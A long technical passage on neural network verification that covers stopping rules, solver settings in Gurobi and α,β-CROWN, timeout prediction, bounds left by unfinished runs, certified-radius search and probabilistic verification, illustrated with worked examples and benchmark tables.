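- **Smallest sampled margin.** This is the lowest margin among a set of sampled inputs. It is an upper bound on f*.
- **Relative interval gap.** Subtract the interval bound from the smallest sampled margin and divide by the size of that margin.
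- **Unstable fraction.** This is the share of units whose interval range contains zero.
- **Local complexity.** This is the logarithm of the number of clearly different gradients among the samples.
- **Effective dimension.** This number estimates how many input coordinates the margin depends on. A gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0) counts as one dimension and (1, 1, 1, 1) as four.

In the worked example, four of these numbers are the same at r = 0.6 and r = 1, given enough samples. Only the relative gap differs: it is 1 at r = 0.6, where the interval bound is 0, and 5 at r = 1, where the bound is −0.8. The larger gap matches the extra work, since r = 1 needs a split and r = 0.6 does not. But at r = 1.19 the gap rises to 119 because the margin in the denominator is only 0.01, and one split is still enough. A large relative gap can mean a loose bound, a true minimum near zero, or both.

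On real benchmarks, the profile helps explain timeouts. Seven of the 30 convolutional instances had an effective dimension above 1,000, and no more than two verifiers certified any of them. The unstable fraction made little difference to the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small. These are correlations across instances that differ in many ways, and Troxell and colleagues do not claim that the profile captures everything that determines run time.

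The constructed families provide stronger evidence because they are built to vary one source of difficulty. In one family, the local complexity is zero and the effective dimension is close to zero, but verifiers still slow down or time out as the interval gap grows, so loose bounds alone are enough to make an instance hard.

Another way to predict run time is to try a small part of the work first. Before its search begins, FocusBranch samples cases of different sizes and measures how many it can prove immediately and how long each bound takes. It uses these figures to estimate the total time for several ways of splitting the problem, then follows the plan with the lowest estimate. On one digit classifier with five changed pixels, this solved 61 of 70 instances, compared with 49 and 56 for two fixed plans. The comparison tests whether the estimates rank the plans usefully, which they can do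 even if the predicted times are far off.

The first pair of bounds is the most useful test of a new instance, because it may already settle the property. If it does not, the profile can suggest whether the likely obstacle is loose bounds, many unstable units or a margin near zero, but none of these results can reliably predict the running time in hours. König left developing features for choosing a solver configuration for each instance to future work. Until such features exist, it is safer to base a time budget on a short trial with the intended verifier and settings, run on a sample of the actual instances, than on the size of the network.

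## Deciding when to stop

A short trial can suggest a time budget, but a time limit is only one of the rules that can end a run. There are four common rules, and they differ in what they leave proved:

| Stop when | What the run has then proved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the sign is settled | f* > 0, or f* < 0 with a counterexample | r = 1, bounds 0.05 and 0.2 |
| the gap is at most ε | f* to within ε, but not always its sign | r = 1.195, ε = 0.01, bounds −0.003 and 0.005 |
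| time runs out | only that f* lies between the current bounds | r = 1, bounds −0.3 and 0.2 |
| a predictor expects a timeout | the same as when time runs out | r = 1, bounds −0.3 and 0.2 |

The choice of stopping rule cannot make a proof wrong, because both bounds are valid throughout a run. One can therefore check them as often as one wants and stop as soon as they settle the question. In a statistical test, checking repeatedly like this would raise the risk of a false positive.

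A run can use several stopping rules, and it ends when the first one applies. The verdict depends on the bounds, not on which rule ended the run. For example, if a run without a sign rule reaches its time limit with a lower bound of 0.05, that bound still proves the property.

### Stopping on the sign

Specialised verifiers stop by default once they have determined the sign of the minimum margin. A MILP solver solves for the minimum, so the user has to configure it to stop earlier. If the model minimises the margin, this takes two settings in Gurobi.

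Gurobi's *BestBdStop* parameter ends a run as soon as the proved bound on the objective is at least as good as a chosen value. When minimising the margin, this is the lower bound, so a small positive value such as 0.0001 stops the run once the solver has proved the property. *BestObjStop* applies the same test to the upper bound, which is the objective value of the best solution found so far (the incumbent). Setting it to −0.0001 stops the run at the first counterexample with a margin of −0.0001 or less.

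The documentation advises including a small tolerance in BestBdStop, because rounding in the bound could otherwise keep the run from stopping. For verification, the tolerance must not push the target below zero. If the intended target is zero and the user enters −0.000001, the run may stop with a lower bound just under zero, which does not verify the network. A target of 0.0001 can be loosened slightly and still leave a positive bound.

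Both settings end the run with the same status, USER_OBJ_LIMIT, which Gurobi defines as reaching a limit on either the best objective or the best bound. A script therefore has to read the two bounds to tell a proof from a counterexample.

A third setting, Cutoff, tells the solver to ignore solutions worse than a given value. With a cutoff of zero, the solver searches only for counterexamples, and if there are none, the property holds. But a user in the forum thread *Terminate optimisation if objective value is close to predefined MIP gap* cites the reference manual to point out that the solver then returns no information about the best solution it found. The two stopping values are more useful for anyone who wants to keep the bounds.

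### Stopping on the gap

Gurobi has two gap settings. *MIPGapAbs* applies to the gap itself (the absolute gap) and defaults to 10⁻¹⁰. *MIPGap* applies to the relative gap, which is the gap divided by the absolute value of the incumbent, and defaults to 10⁻⁴. Either setting can end the run, and the solver then reports the result as optimal.

To stop at a gap of ε, one sets MIPGapAbs to ε and MIPGap to 0. If MIPGap stays at its default and the incumbent is 500, the relative rule ends the run at a gap of 0.05, even if ε is 0.01.

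The final gap may be much smaller than ε because, as Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* explains, the gap improves in jumps. In the worked example with r = 1, a single split reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0, so runs with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.001 stop at the same point.

The relative gap is a poor guide when f* is near zero, because the incumbent in the denominator is then near zero too:

| r | f* | Lower bound | Upper bound | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
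|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1.15 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 150% |
| 1.15, better incumbent | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 300% |
| 1.195 | 0.005 | −0.003 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 160% |
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |

In the third row, the solver has found the exact minimum and halved the absolute gap, but the relative gap has doubled. Gurobi notes that this can happen when the two bounds have opposite signs, as they usually do before a verification run reaches a verdict. In the last row, the relative gap stays infinite until the lower bound is exactly zero.

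A relative gap tolerance can also keep a run going long after the sign of f* is known. At r = 1.19, where f* is 0.01, the default tolerance of 10⁻⁴ requires an absolute gap below 10⁻⁶, although any positive lower bound would have proved the property.

The status "optimal" means only that the gap is small enough, so it doesn't settle whether the property holds. With an absolute tolerance of ε = 0.01 and bounds of −0.003 and 0.005, the solver returns "optimal", but the property may still hold or fail. The relative rule cannot produce this result at its default setting, only with a tolerance of 100% or more. If the incumbent is positive and the relative gap is below 100%, the gap is smaller than the incumbent, so the lower bound must also be positive.

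Under the absolute rule, a gap of at most ε settles the sign of f* whenever f* is further than ε from zero. If f* is greater than ε, the upper bound is too, so the lower bound, which is at most ε below it, is positive. Likewise, if f* is less than −ε, the upper bound is negative. If f* is within ε of zero, the rule doesn't guarantee the sign. Since ε is in the units of the margin, anyone who rescales the network's scores must rescale ε too.

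α,β-CROWN has a minimisation mode that works with the same two bounds. As Li and colleagues describe it, the search ends when it uses up its computing budget, and a small gap between the best value found and the lowest bound over the remaining subproblems certifies that the value is nearly optimal. Their example code prints only the best value found. That number is an upper bound, so a positive one does not prove the property.

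### E-Globe: tighter upper bounds and the ε rule

The verifier E-Globe uses the ε rule as its main stopping rule. Li, Kazi and colleagues class it as incomplete, because a run may stop with a small gap that contains zero. Its new component is the way it computes upper bounds. For an unstable unit with input t and output y, it writes

t = p − q, y = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq = 0.

The last condition is a complementarity constraint, which forces p or q to be zero. If t = 0.5, then p = 0.5 and q = 0, so y = 0.5. If t = −0.5, then p = 0 and q = 0.5, so y = 0. The encoding is exact, like the MILP encoding, but its non-convexity comes from the product pq rather than from integer variables.

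These conditions come from describing ReLU(t) as the non-negative number closest to t, with q as the multiplier of the constraint y ≥ 0. The preprint prints the first condition with the wrong sign, as t = p + q, in its derivation and in an appendix. With that sign, the worked example with r = 1 would allow x = 1 with y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.5. The margin would then appear to be −0.8, although f(1) is 0.2.

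With the correct sign, every point that satisfies the constraints corresponds to a real evaluation of the network at some allowed x. The objective value there is f(x), which is an upper bound on f* even if the solver has stopped at a poor local minimum.

A run then goes as follows:

1. α-CROWN computes the units' ranges and a lower bound for the whole allowed set. If the bound is positive, the run ends with "safe".
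2. The nonlinear solver IPOPT looks for a point with a low margin. If the margin is negative, the run ends with "unsafe".
3. Otherwise the verifier splits on an unstable unit, and β-CROWN computes a lower bound for each child.
4. After a set number of β-CROWN bounds, IPOPT runs again on the current subproblem. Li, Kazi and colleagues suggest choosing this number so that the β-CROWN computations take about as long as one IPOPT run.
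5. The search ends when the gap is at most ε, when no open leaf is left, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The global lower bound in step 5 must be the minimum over the leaves, as explained for branch and bound. According to the paper, every result comes with an interval no wider than ε, but a run that stops at the round limit may leave a wider one.

#### How close the upper bounds are

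The comparison with PGD on 100 CIFAR-10 images, mentioned earlier for a radius of 0.01, also covered a radius of 0.03:

| Method | r | Mean distance from f* | Mean distance relative to f* | Images with a bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.17 | 32% | 21% |
| E-Globe | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.09% | 100% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 0.204 | 578% | 42% |
| E-Globe | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.8% | 100% |

The last column makes PGD look worse than it is, because it counts only PGD's counterexamples. The distances are better evidence, and they clearly favour E-Globe. PGD's absolute error is about the same at both radii, but its relative error is 18 times as large at radius 0.03. Values of f* close to zero could explain this.

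The solver does well partly because it usually settles the phases clearly. If no unit has p and q both near zero, and a standard regularity condition holds, the solution is the best one for its combination of phases. In these tests, the solver usually left fewer than five units ambiguous, and never more than ten. But a solution can be the best for its own phases and still miss the global minimum. In the worked example with r = 1.5, the point x = −0.7 has two clearly inactive units and a margin of 0.2, the lowest possible with those phases. The true minimum, −0.3, occurs with different phases.

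On ten digit images at a radius of 0.1, E-Globe's upper bound was on average 0.43 above f*, while α-CROWN's lower bound was 35.53 below it. The paper presents this as a comparison of tightness, but the two bounds lie on opposite sides of f*. The average gap between them was about 36, and about 99% of it was below f*, so a better upper bound can do little to close it. At a radius of 0.01, the two distances were 0.0004 and 0.47.

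#### Run time compared with MILP

Li, Kazi and colleagues also timed the upper-bound solver against Gurobi on 100 CIFAR-10 instances, with a cap of 2,500 seconds. They compared the times with the number of binary variables, one for each unstable unit. The upper-bound solver took between 0 and 30 seconds on instances with up to about 180 binary variables. Gurobi's times rose almost exponentially with the number of variables, from milliseconds to hundreds of seconds and then past the cap. Gurobi could be faster when there were few binary variables, but it was typically about 100 times slower when there were more than about 120.

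Many Gurobi runs hit the cap, and the comparison counts each of them as 2,500 seconds, so the true ratio for those instances could be higher. But the comparison favours E-Globe in another way, because a finished MILP run also proves that no lower margin exists, which the upper-bound solver does not. The paper doesn't explain how it obtained f* for the capped instances, beyond saying that f* came from an exact or "high-fidelity" solver.

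Li, Kazi and colleagues tested the ε rule with the complete verifier on a single instance, case 42, which took the MILP solver more than 2,000 seconds. They tried seven values of ε from 0.01 to 1 and found that the speedup over MILP grew rapidly with ε. The gap shrank mainly because the lower bound rose, as the upper bound was close to f* from the start. They conclude that the speedup is two to three orders of magnitude, depending on ε.

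One instance cannot show how large the speedup is in general. The largest values of ε may also leave the property undecided, since a gap of 1 is guaranteed to determine the sign of f* only if f* is above 1 or below −1. A fairer comparison would stop both solvers at the same gap, or stop each one when it has determined the sign.

The networks were small and fully connected, with two hidden layers of 50 units for digits and two of 256 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network classified only about 57% of images correctly. Li, Kazi and colleagues recommend E-Globe for instances with at least a few hundred binary variables, but they describe its run time only for instances with up to about 180.

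#### Why a forward pass is still necessary

IPOPT has trouble with the condition pq = 0, so E-Globe replaces it with pq ≤ δ, where δ is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. Li, Kazi and colleagues report that this changes the upper bound by less than 10⁻⁵, but the change can be larger in the worst case. If t = 0, then p = q = √δ satisfies the softened constraint. With δ = 10⁻⁵, a unit that should output 0 can therefore output about 0.003, and the weights of later layers may enlarge this error.

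A reported margin of −0.002 could therefore belong to an input whose real margin is positive. One can correct this by taking x from the solution, moving any out-of-range coordinate back to its limit, and running the network on the result. The margin from this forward pass is a valid upper bound for any δ, apart from rounding error in the pass.

### Stopping when time runs out

In α,β-CROWN, the setting "bab/timeout" limits the time, and Li and colleagues give its default as 360 seconds. A second setting, "bab/max_iterations", limits the number of rounds of refinement. Setting it to 1 skips branch and bound and returns the first bound from propagation.

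Gurobi's limits include time, nodes and memory, and its *Optimization Status Codes* lists separate codes for the time and node limits. A run may continue well past its limit because the solver checks only at certain points, according to Gurobi's *Parameter Groups*. A schedule of thousands of runs should therefore include some slack.

With a time limit, the same run may prove a property on a fast computer and end as "unknown" on a slow one. A limit on nodes or rounds avoids most of this dependence on the machine, but makes the total time harder to plan.

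### Predicting a timeout

Runs that time out can take up nearly all the computation in an experiment. In a set of 500 CIFAR-10 instances called Marabou, after the verifier, α,β-CROWN solved 193 instances with a limit of 600 seconds each. The other 307 runs used about 51 of the 52 GPU hours. Recognising and stopping such runs early would free most of that time for other instances.

In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) train a classifier to decide when to stop a verification run. Every 10 seconds, it estimates from the state of the run whether the verifier will fail to finish within the 600-second limit. If its confidence that the verifier will not finish in time exceeds a threshold θ, the run stops and returns "unknown".

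Some of the classifier's inputs, called features, stay fixed during the run. They include the margin at the nominal input, the margin that the failed attack reached, the first bounds and the number of unstable units. Others change as the search proceeds:

- the current global bounds
- the number of subproblems created and the number bounded so far
- the share of subproblems already settled
- the depth of the search tree
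- the number of GPU batches and the time the last one took

Each checkpoint has its own random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees and is trained on earlier runs whose outcome is known. Training one forest takes about 0.16 seconds, so nearly all the preparation time goes into those earlier runs.

For α,β-CROWN, the most useful features were the number of subproblems, the number of those already bounded, and the global lower bound. The bounds from before the search mattered mostly at the early checkpoints. The number of unstable units contributed little. It determines the maximum depth of the search tree, and Kaulen and colleagues suggest that it contributed little because a 600-second run is too short to explore the whole tree.

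They also tried to predict the running time itself from the features at 10 seconds. This worked well on two fully connected digit networks but did not generalise well enough to be useful. It is easier to predict whether a run will finish within a given limit than how long it will take.

#### Savings and losses

The experiment covered 11 benchmarks and three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval). Some verifiers could not read some networks, which left 27 combinations. With θ = 0.99, the mean reduction in running time across these combinations was 64%. The total running time fell further, by 77%, from about 1,072 to 242 GPU hours, because the savings were largest where the most runs timed out.

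Among runs that lasted beyond the first checkpoint, the classifier identified 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable instances. (König reports 85% in his thesis, with slightly different results on a few benchmarks.) The overall loss was below 5% because the verifiers solved many instances within the first 10 seconds. Across all combinations, the number solved fell by 41, from 13,348 to 13,307.

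The averages hide large differences between benchmarks, as these results for α,β-CROWN show:

| Benchmark | Instances | Solved without early stopping | Solved with it | GPU hours without | GPU hours with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected ("5 100") | 960 | 868 | 868 | 31.44 | 21.97 |
| Digits, convolutional ("Conv Small") | 980 | 979 | 969 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 ("Marabou") | 500 | 193 | 192 | 51.73 | 2.47 |
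| CIFAR-10, vision transformer ("ViT") | 500 | 251 | 251 | 41.86 | 1.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 | 360 | 24.73 | 4.91 |

On Conv Small, early stopping lost ten solved instances and saved about 15 minutes. Only one of the 980 instances had timed out, so the classifier had almost no timeouts to learn from and there was little time to save. VeriNet had the opposite problem on the Marabou benchmark, where few instances were solved after the first checkpoint. The classifier stopped 53% of these, which lost eight solved instances.

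In these tests, Kaulen and colleagues ran every instance to the end, recorded the features along the way, and then worked out when the classifier would have stopped each run. This is a reasonable way to compare thresholds because it applies every threshold to the same runs. But the simulation leaves out any time needed to pause the verifier and read its state.

The savings also leave out the time needed to produce the training data. For each combination, the classifier learned from 80% of the instances, all run for up to 600 seconds, and was tested on the remaining 20%, rotating so that every instance was tested once. With 500 new instances, this split would mean running 400 in full and saving time only on the last 100. The method is therefore worthwhile mainly when many more instances will come from the same network and verifier, or if a much smaller training set is enough. Kaulen and colleagues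 did not test whether a classifier trained on one network works on another.

#### What a wrong prediction costs

If the classifier fails to predict a timeout, the run continues to the time limit and wastes as much time as it would have without the classifier. If it stops a solvable instance, the verifier returns "unknown" for a property it could have proved or disproved.

Neither mistake can produce a false proof. The verifier declares a property proved only when its lower bound is positive, and the classifier does not affect that bound. The classifier can only replace a future verdict with "unknown", so its errors reduce coverage, the share of instances with a verdict, but not soundness. This holds only if nobody treats a predicted timeout as a verdict, since it is not evidence that the property fails.

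### Choosing ε, the time limit and the threshold

All three values can come from a trial like the one recommended earlier for the time budget. The trial should run on the intended machine with the longest practical time limit and record the bounds every few seconds.

1. **Decide whether the value of f* matters.** If only the sign matters, use the sign rule and leave MIPGapAbs at its default, so that the solver does not stop with a small gap around zero.

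2. **If the value matters, choose ε in units of the margin.** Start with the largest error that would make no difference to how the result is used. Then check the effect on the verdicts. A run that stops on the ε rule can leave the sign open only if its upper bound is between 0 and ε. If 3% of the upper bounds in the trial are in that range for ε = 0.1, and 0.5% for ε = 0.02, the smaller value leaves fewer verdicts open but takes longer. One can also activate both rules and require the run to continue until the gap is at most ε and the sign is settled, with the time limit as a backstop. In any case, ε should be well above the solver's numerical tolerances.

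3. **Choose the time limit by the cost of each additional verdict.** Suppose that 78 of 100 trial instances finish within 60 seconds and another eight within 600. Raising the limit from 60 to 600 seconds adds at most 540 seconds for each of the 22 instances still running, or 3.3 hours in total. That is about 25 minutes per additional verdict. If this is too much, a limit between the two may be better, and the recorded times show what it would cost.

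4. **Check whether a predictor is worthwhile.** It needs examples of both outcomes: runs that time out, and runs that finish after the first checkpoint. If almost every instance finishes, there is little to save. If almost none finishes late, a shorter time limit does the same job without a classifier.

5. **Choose θ by simulation.** Train the classifier on part of the trial, apply several thresholds to the rest, and compare the hours saved with the verdicts lost.

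The results for α,β-CROWN, added up over the 11 benchmarks, show what such a comparison can look like:

| θ | GPU hours | Solved | Extra hours per additional instance solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 5,625 | |
| 0.9 | 48.9 | 5,744 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 71.4 | 5,768 | 0.94 |
| no early stopping | 325.8 | 5,785 | 15 |

Each figure in the last column compares a row with the one above it. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 took about seven more minutes of GPU time for each additional instance solved, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 took nearly an hour. Running everything to the limit took 15 hours for each of the last 17 instances. Ten of those 17 were on Conv Small, where a threshold of 0.9 lost as many instances as 0.99, so a stricter threshold does not make up for missing training examples.

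For a rough survey of many networks, 0.5 or 0.9 may be enough. If every additional verdict matters, one can use 0.99 for a first pass, then spend the remaining time rerunning the stopped instances, starting with those whose lower bounds were closest to zero. If the verifier can save the open subproblems, doing so avoids repeating the work of the first pass.

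## Using the bounds left by an unfinished run

A run that ends as "unknown" still leaves two valid bounds. In the worked example with r = 1, they are −0.3 and 0.2 after the first relaxation, so the true minimum f* lies between them. That leaves the property undecided, but it decides every requirement whose threshold is outside the interval:

| Requirement for every allowed input | Status at r = 1 |
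|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ −0.3: no rival label ever leads by more than 0.3 | proved |
| f(x) > 0: the label never changes | open |
| f(x) ≥ 0.25: the original label always leads by at least 0.25 | disproved by x = 0 |

The weaker requirement in the first row can be enough in practice. For example, a system might act on a label only if it leads all others by at least 0.5, and otherwise hand the case to a person. It would then never act on a rival label that leads by at most 0.3.

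If the verifier bounds each rival label separately, an unfinished run can also show which mistakes are impossible. For example, if the original label is 4 and the lower bounds are positive for every rival except 9, the network labels every allowed input as either 4 or 9.

Some applications can use the bounds without a verdict. Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to enclose all the states that a machine controlled by a network can reach in one step. This box is then the allowed set for the next step. Loose bounds make the box larger than necessary, but it still contains every reachable state.

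### From bounds to a certified radius

In the example, the first relaxation proves the property for every r below 0.7, and an attack with a suitable starting point breaks it for every r above 1.2. So we know, without any splitting, that the breaking radius is between 0.7 and 1.2.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, give a search that narrows such an interval to a chosen width δ. It starts from a radius with a proof and a larger one with a counterexample, then repeats these steps:

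1. Run the verifier at the midpoint of the interval.
2. If it finds a proof, raise the lower end to that radius.
3. If it finds a counterexample, reduce the upper end to the counterexample's distance from the nominal input, which may be less than the radius tried.
4. If it times out, leave both ends where they are and try a radius closer to one of them. The search first tries a quarter of the way up from the lower end, then a quarter of the way down from the upper end, then an eighth, and so on. After the next proof or counterexample, it returns to midpoints.

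Here is how the search might begin with a verifier that has only the first relaxation and an attack:

| r tried | Result | Interval for the breaking radius |
|---|---|---|
| | | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | unknown | 0 to 2 |
| 0.5 | proved | 0.5 to 2 |
| 1.25 | counterexample at x = 1.22 | 0.5 to 1.22 |
| 0.86 | unknown | 0.5 to 1.22 |
| 0.68 | proved | 0.68 to 1.22 |

With this verifier, the interval can approach 0.7 to 1.2 but never become narrower than that, so if δ is small, the search would use up its time budget.

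A timeout must not move either end of the interval, because it shows neither that the property holds at that radius nor that it fails. If the search treated the timeout at r = 1 as a violation, the upper end would become 1, and the interval would exclude the true breaking radius of 1.2. At r = 1.21 the relaxation proves nothing, and an attack may well miss the counterexamples between 1.2 and 1.21, so the search could time out there too. If it treated that timeout as a proof, the lower end would become 1.21, and the search would report that radius as certified even though the property fails there.

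Elsaleh and colleagues ran this search on 1,000 images of digits with δ = 0.001, using Marabou and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The search reached this precision within the time limit for only 160 images, or 185 with a form of reuse described below. For the others, the last interval is still valid but wider than δ.

A positive lower bound can also certify radii somewhat larger than the one tried. Suppose we can prove that the margin falls by at most K per unit increase in radius. A lower bound L at radius r then proves the property for every radius below r + L/K. In the example K is 1, so the bound of 0.2 at r = 1 proves every radius below 1.2. For a deep network, the smallest K we can prove is often much too large, so the extra radius is small.

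### Timeouts in the search for an explanation

Other searches that call a verifier repeatedly also need a rule for handling timeouts. One example is the search for a verified explanation, a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantees the label under any permitted change to the other pixels. The search lets more and more pixels vary, using the verifier each time to check whether the label can change.

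Elsaleh and colleagues treat a timeout as a violation, so the pixel stays fixed. This is safe because fixing a pixel only shrinks the allowed set, but the explanation may include many pixels that don't matter.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) puts pixels whose queries time out into a third group, "unknown", and lets them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 230,000 ReLUs, averaged over only three images, the standard method took about seven hours per image and produced explanations of 731 pixels, without a counterexample for any of them. With the third group, the explanations had 733 pixels, 467 of them with a counterexample, and the time fell to 1.8 hours. The counterexamples may also change unknown pixels, so they don't show that the label would change if the unknown pixels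 were fixed.

### Combining several runs

If several runs bound the same margin over the same allowed set, the largest of their lower bounds is valid, and so is the smallest of their upper bounds. For example, at r = 1.3:

| Run | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Splits on the second unit, but its attack stalls left of zero | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Does not split, but its attack starts at 0.9 and reaches 1.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
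| Combined | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Together, the two runs determine f* exactly, which neither does alone, but the second run had already shown that the property fails. Combining bounds in this way never determines the sign of f* when no single run has done so, because the largest lower bound is positive only if one of the runs had a positive lower bound.

Combining the bounds from several unfinished runs, region by region, can prove a property that no single run proved. Suppose that at r = 1 one run proves the property for x ≤ 0.5 and another proves it for x ≥ 0.5, but both then time out and return "unknown". Together they cover every allowed input, so the property holds. In general, we can take the largest lower bound that any run found for each region, and the smallest of these is a lower bound on f*.

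Bounds also carry over between radii. A lower bound at one radius holds at every smaller radius, because there are fewer inputs to cover, and an upper bound holds at every larger radius, because the input that produced it is still allowed. If a combined lower bound exceeds the combined upper bound by more than rounding could cause, at least one run contains an error.

### What a partly closed tree proves

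A closed leaf is a proof for all the inputs in it, and it remains one if the run later times out. It is tempting to report that a run which closed 90% of its leaves has proved 90% of the property, but leaves can contain very different amounts of the input range. If a verifier splits on both units of the example at r = 1, it gets four leaves:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs in the leaf | Share of the range |
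|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 50% |
| inactive | active | none | 0% |
| active | inactive | 0 to 0.5 | 25% |
| active | active | 0.5 to 1 | 25% |

A run that has closed the second and third leaves has closed half the tree but covered only a quarter of the range. If it had closed the first and third instead, it would have covered three quarters.

Even the share of the range is a probability only if every input is equally likely. It also gives little protection against an attacker, who can choose an input from the part that is still unresolved.

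A closed leaf is usually more useful to a user if it comes from input splits than from ReLU splits. After input splits, a leaf is a box of inputs, which a user can describe in terms of the specification, for example "the property holds for x ≤ 0.5". After ReLU splits, a leaf is defined by the signs of hidden units, which rarely mean anything to a user. The verifier can still use such a leaf, because any remaining counterexample must be in an open leaf.

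### Bounds on a probability

A different kind of branch and bound gives each closed region its probability as a weight. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, assume that inputs follow a known distribution and bound the probability p that a condition holds. The bounds start at 0 and 1. In each round, the algorithm:

1. selects the open boxes with the highest probability;
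2. bounds the margin in each of them from below and above, with CROWN;
3. adds a box's probability to the lower bound on p if the condition holds throughout the box, or subtracts it from the upper bound if the condition fails throughout;
4. splits the remaining selected boxes in two.

Take the example with r = 1.5 and suppose that x is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The margin is negative for x above 1.2, which is a tenth of the range, so p is 0.9. The bounds develop as follows:

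| Round | Settled in this round | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −1.5 to 0 holds | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.75 holds | 0.75 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1.125 holds | 0.875 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.3125 to 1.5 fails | 0.875 to 0.9375 |
| 6 | 1.21875 to 1.3125 fails | 0.875 to 0.90625 |

The bounds are valid after every round and never get worse. Since the property fails, an ordinary verifier would have stopped at the first counterexample without measuring how common counterexamples are.

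Bounds on probabilities can also settle fairness questions. One fairness criterion requires the approval rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. If the disadvantaged group's rate is between 41% and 44% and the advantaged group's is between 45% and 50%, the ratio is at least 0.41/0.50 = 0.82. The criterion is therefore met, and the run can stop without finding either rate exactly.

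Boetius and colleagues tested the algorithm on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between crewless aircraft. They bounded the share of inputs that violate a safety property, with inputs drawn uniformly:

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% |
| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% |
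| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% |

The exact figures come from another tool, ProVe_SLR, which needed between 4.5 and 12.5 hours per network on more powerful hardware. A third tool, ε-ProVe, computes only an upper bound, which is correct with 99.9% confidence. The new algorithm found a tighter, guaranteed bound in less time than ε-ProVe in 13 of 36 cases but not in the other 23, so a user who can accept a small chance of error may still prefer ε-ProVe.

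On small fairness problems that both tools solved, Boetius and colleagues' verifier took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for the earlier verifier FairSquare. For the robustness of one ACAS Xu network, it took a mean of 21 seconds, compared with the 33 minutes that SpaceScanner's developers reported. The second comparison is less exact because Boetius and colleagues had to choose their own test inputs, though they used slower hardware.

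They prove that the bounds converge to p under mild conditions, including that a margin of exactly zero has probability zero. The proof does not cover the splitting rule that worked best in their experiments, but it covers a variant that performed similarly. A claim such as "p is at least 0.9" may stay undecided forever if p is exactly 0.9; the same problem arises when the true minimum is zero. The published method does not account for rounding errors in the probabilities.

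Splitting boxes limits the method to networks with few inputs. On fairness problems derived from US census data, it solved instances with up to seven input variables in under 30 minutes but took more than an hour with eight. Splitting ReLUs might scale better, but the probability of the resulting regions is much harder to compute than that of a box. *BaB-prob* (2025), which splits ReLUs, keeps valid bounds on the probability at every iteration. Unlike box splitting, it provably ends after finitely many steps, because a region's upper and lower bounds are equal once it has no unstable units left.

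### Starting a later query from earlier work

A search for a radius or an explanation sends the verifier many similar queries about one network. A later query can reuse the results of an earlier one, finished or not, but each kind of result has its own condition:

| Saved result | Valid for a later query if | Must be recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| The splits that define the leaves | the leaves cover every case | the bound of every leaf |
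| A lower bound | the allowed set is the same or smaller | nothing |
| A combination of phases without a counterexample | the allowed set is the same or smaller | nothing |
| The input with the lowest margin | the input is still allowed | nothing |

#### Saved leaves

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban reuse leaves in their search for explanations, where the allowed set usually grows from one query to the next. The verifier saves only the splits and recomputes the bound for each leaf. In the example, the leaves x ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5 from a run at r = 1 also prove the property at r = 1.1, without a new search. At r = 1.3, the second leaf is no longer closed because its new bound is −0.1.

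As printed, their algorithm loses a leaf at every timeout, because it removes each leaf from the list before bounding it and, when time runs out, saves only the closed leaves and those still on the list. If the lost leaf were x ≥ 0.5, a later query at r = 1.3 would examine only x ≤ 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the property holds. The implementation, as they describe it, avoids this because it never starts from the leaves of a run that timed out. They expected inherited leaves to cause further timeouts, so it starts from scratch or goes back to an earlier run. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about reusing unfinished trees.

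The mean times per explanation, with and without saved leaves, were:

| ReLUs in the network | Images | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (traffic signs) | 100 | 477 s | 275 s |
| 100 (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 198 s | 111 s |
| about 24,600 (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 1,367 s | 1,374 s |
| about 230,000 (CIFAR-10) | 3 | 8,284 s | 8,231 s |

Reuse made the search more than 1.7 times as fast on the small networks but had almost no effect on the large ones. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban suggest that with so many units, a split that helped one query is unlikely to help the next. (The last two rows are for explanations with the "unknown" group.)

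Saving too many leaves can slow the search, because the verifier has to bound all of them before it can do anything else. On a convolutional digit classifier, the complete method took 613 seconds when it discarded any set of more than 25 leaves, and 786 seconds with no limit. On the small traffic-sign network, however, it took 41 seconds with a limit of 25 and 29 seconds with a limit of 500, so the limit needs tuning for each network.

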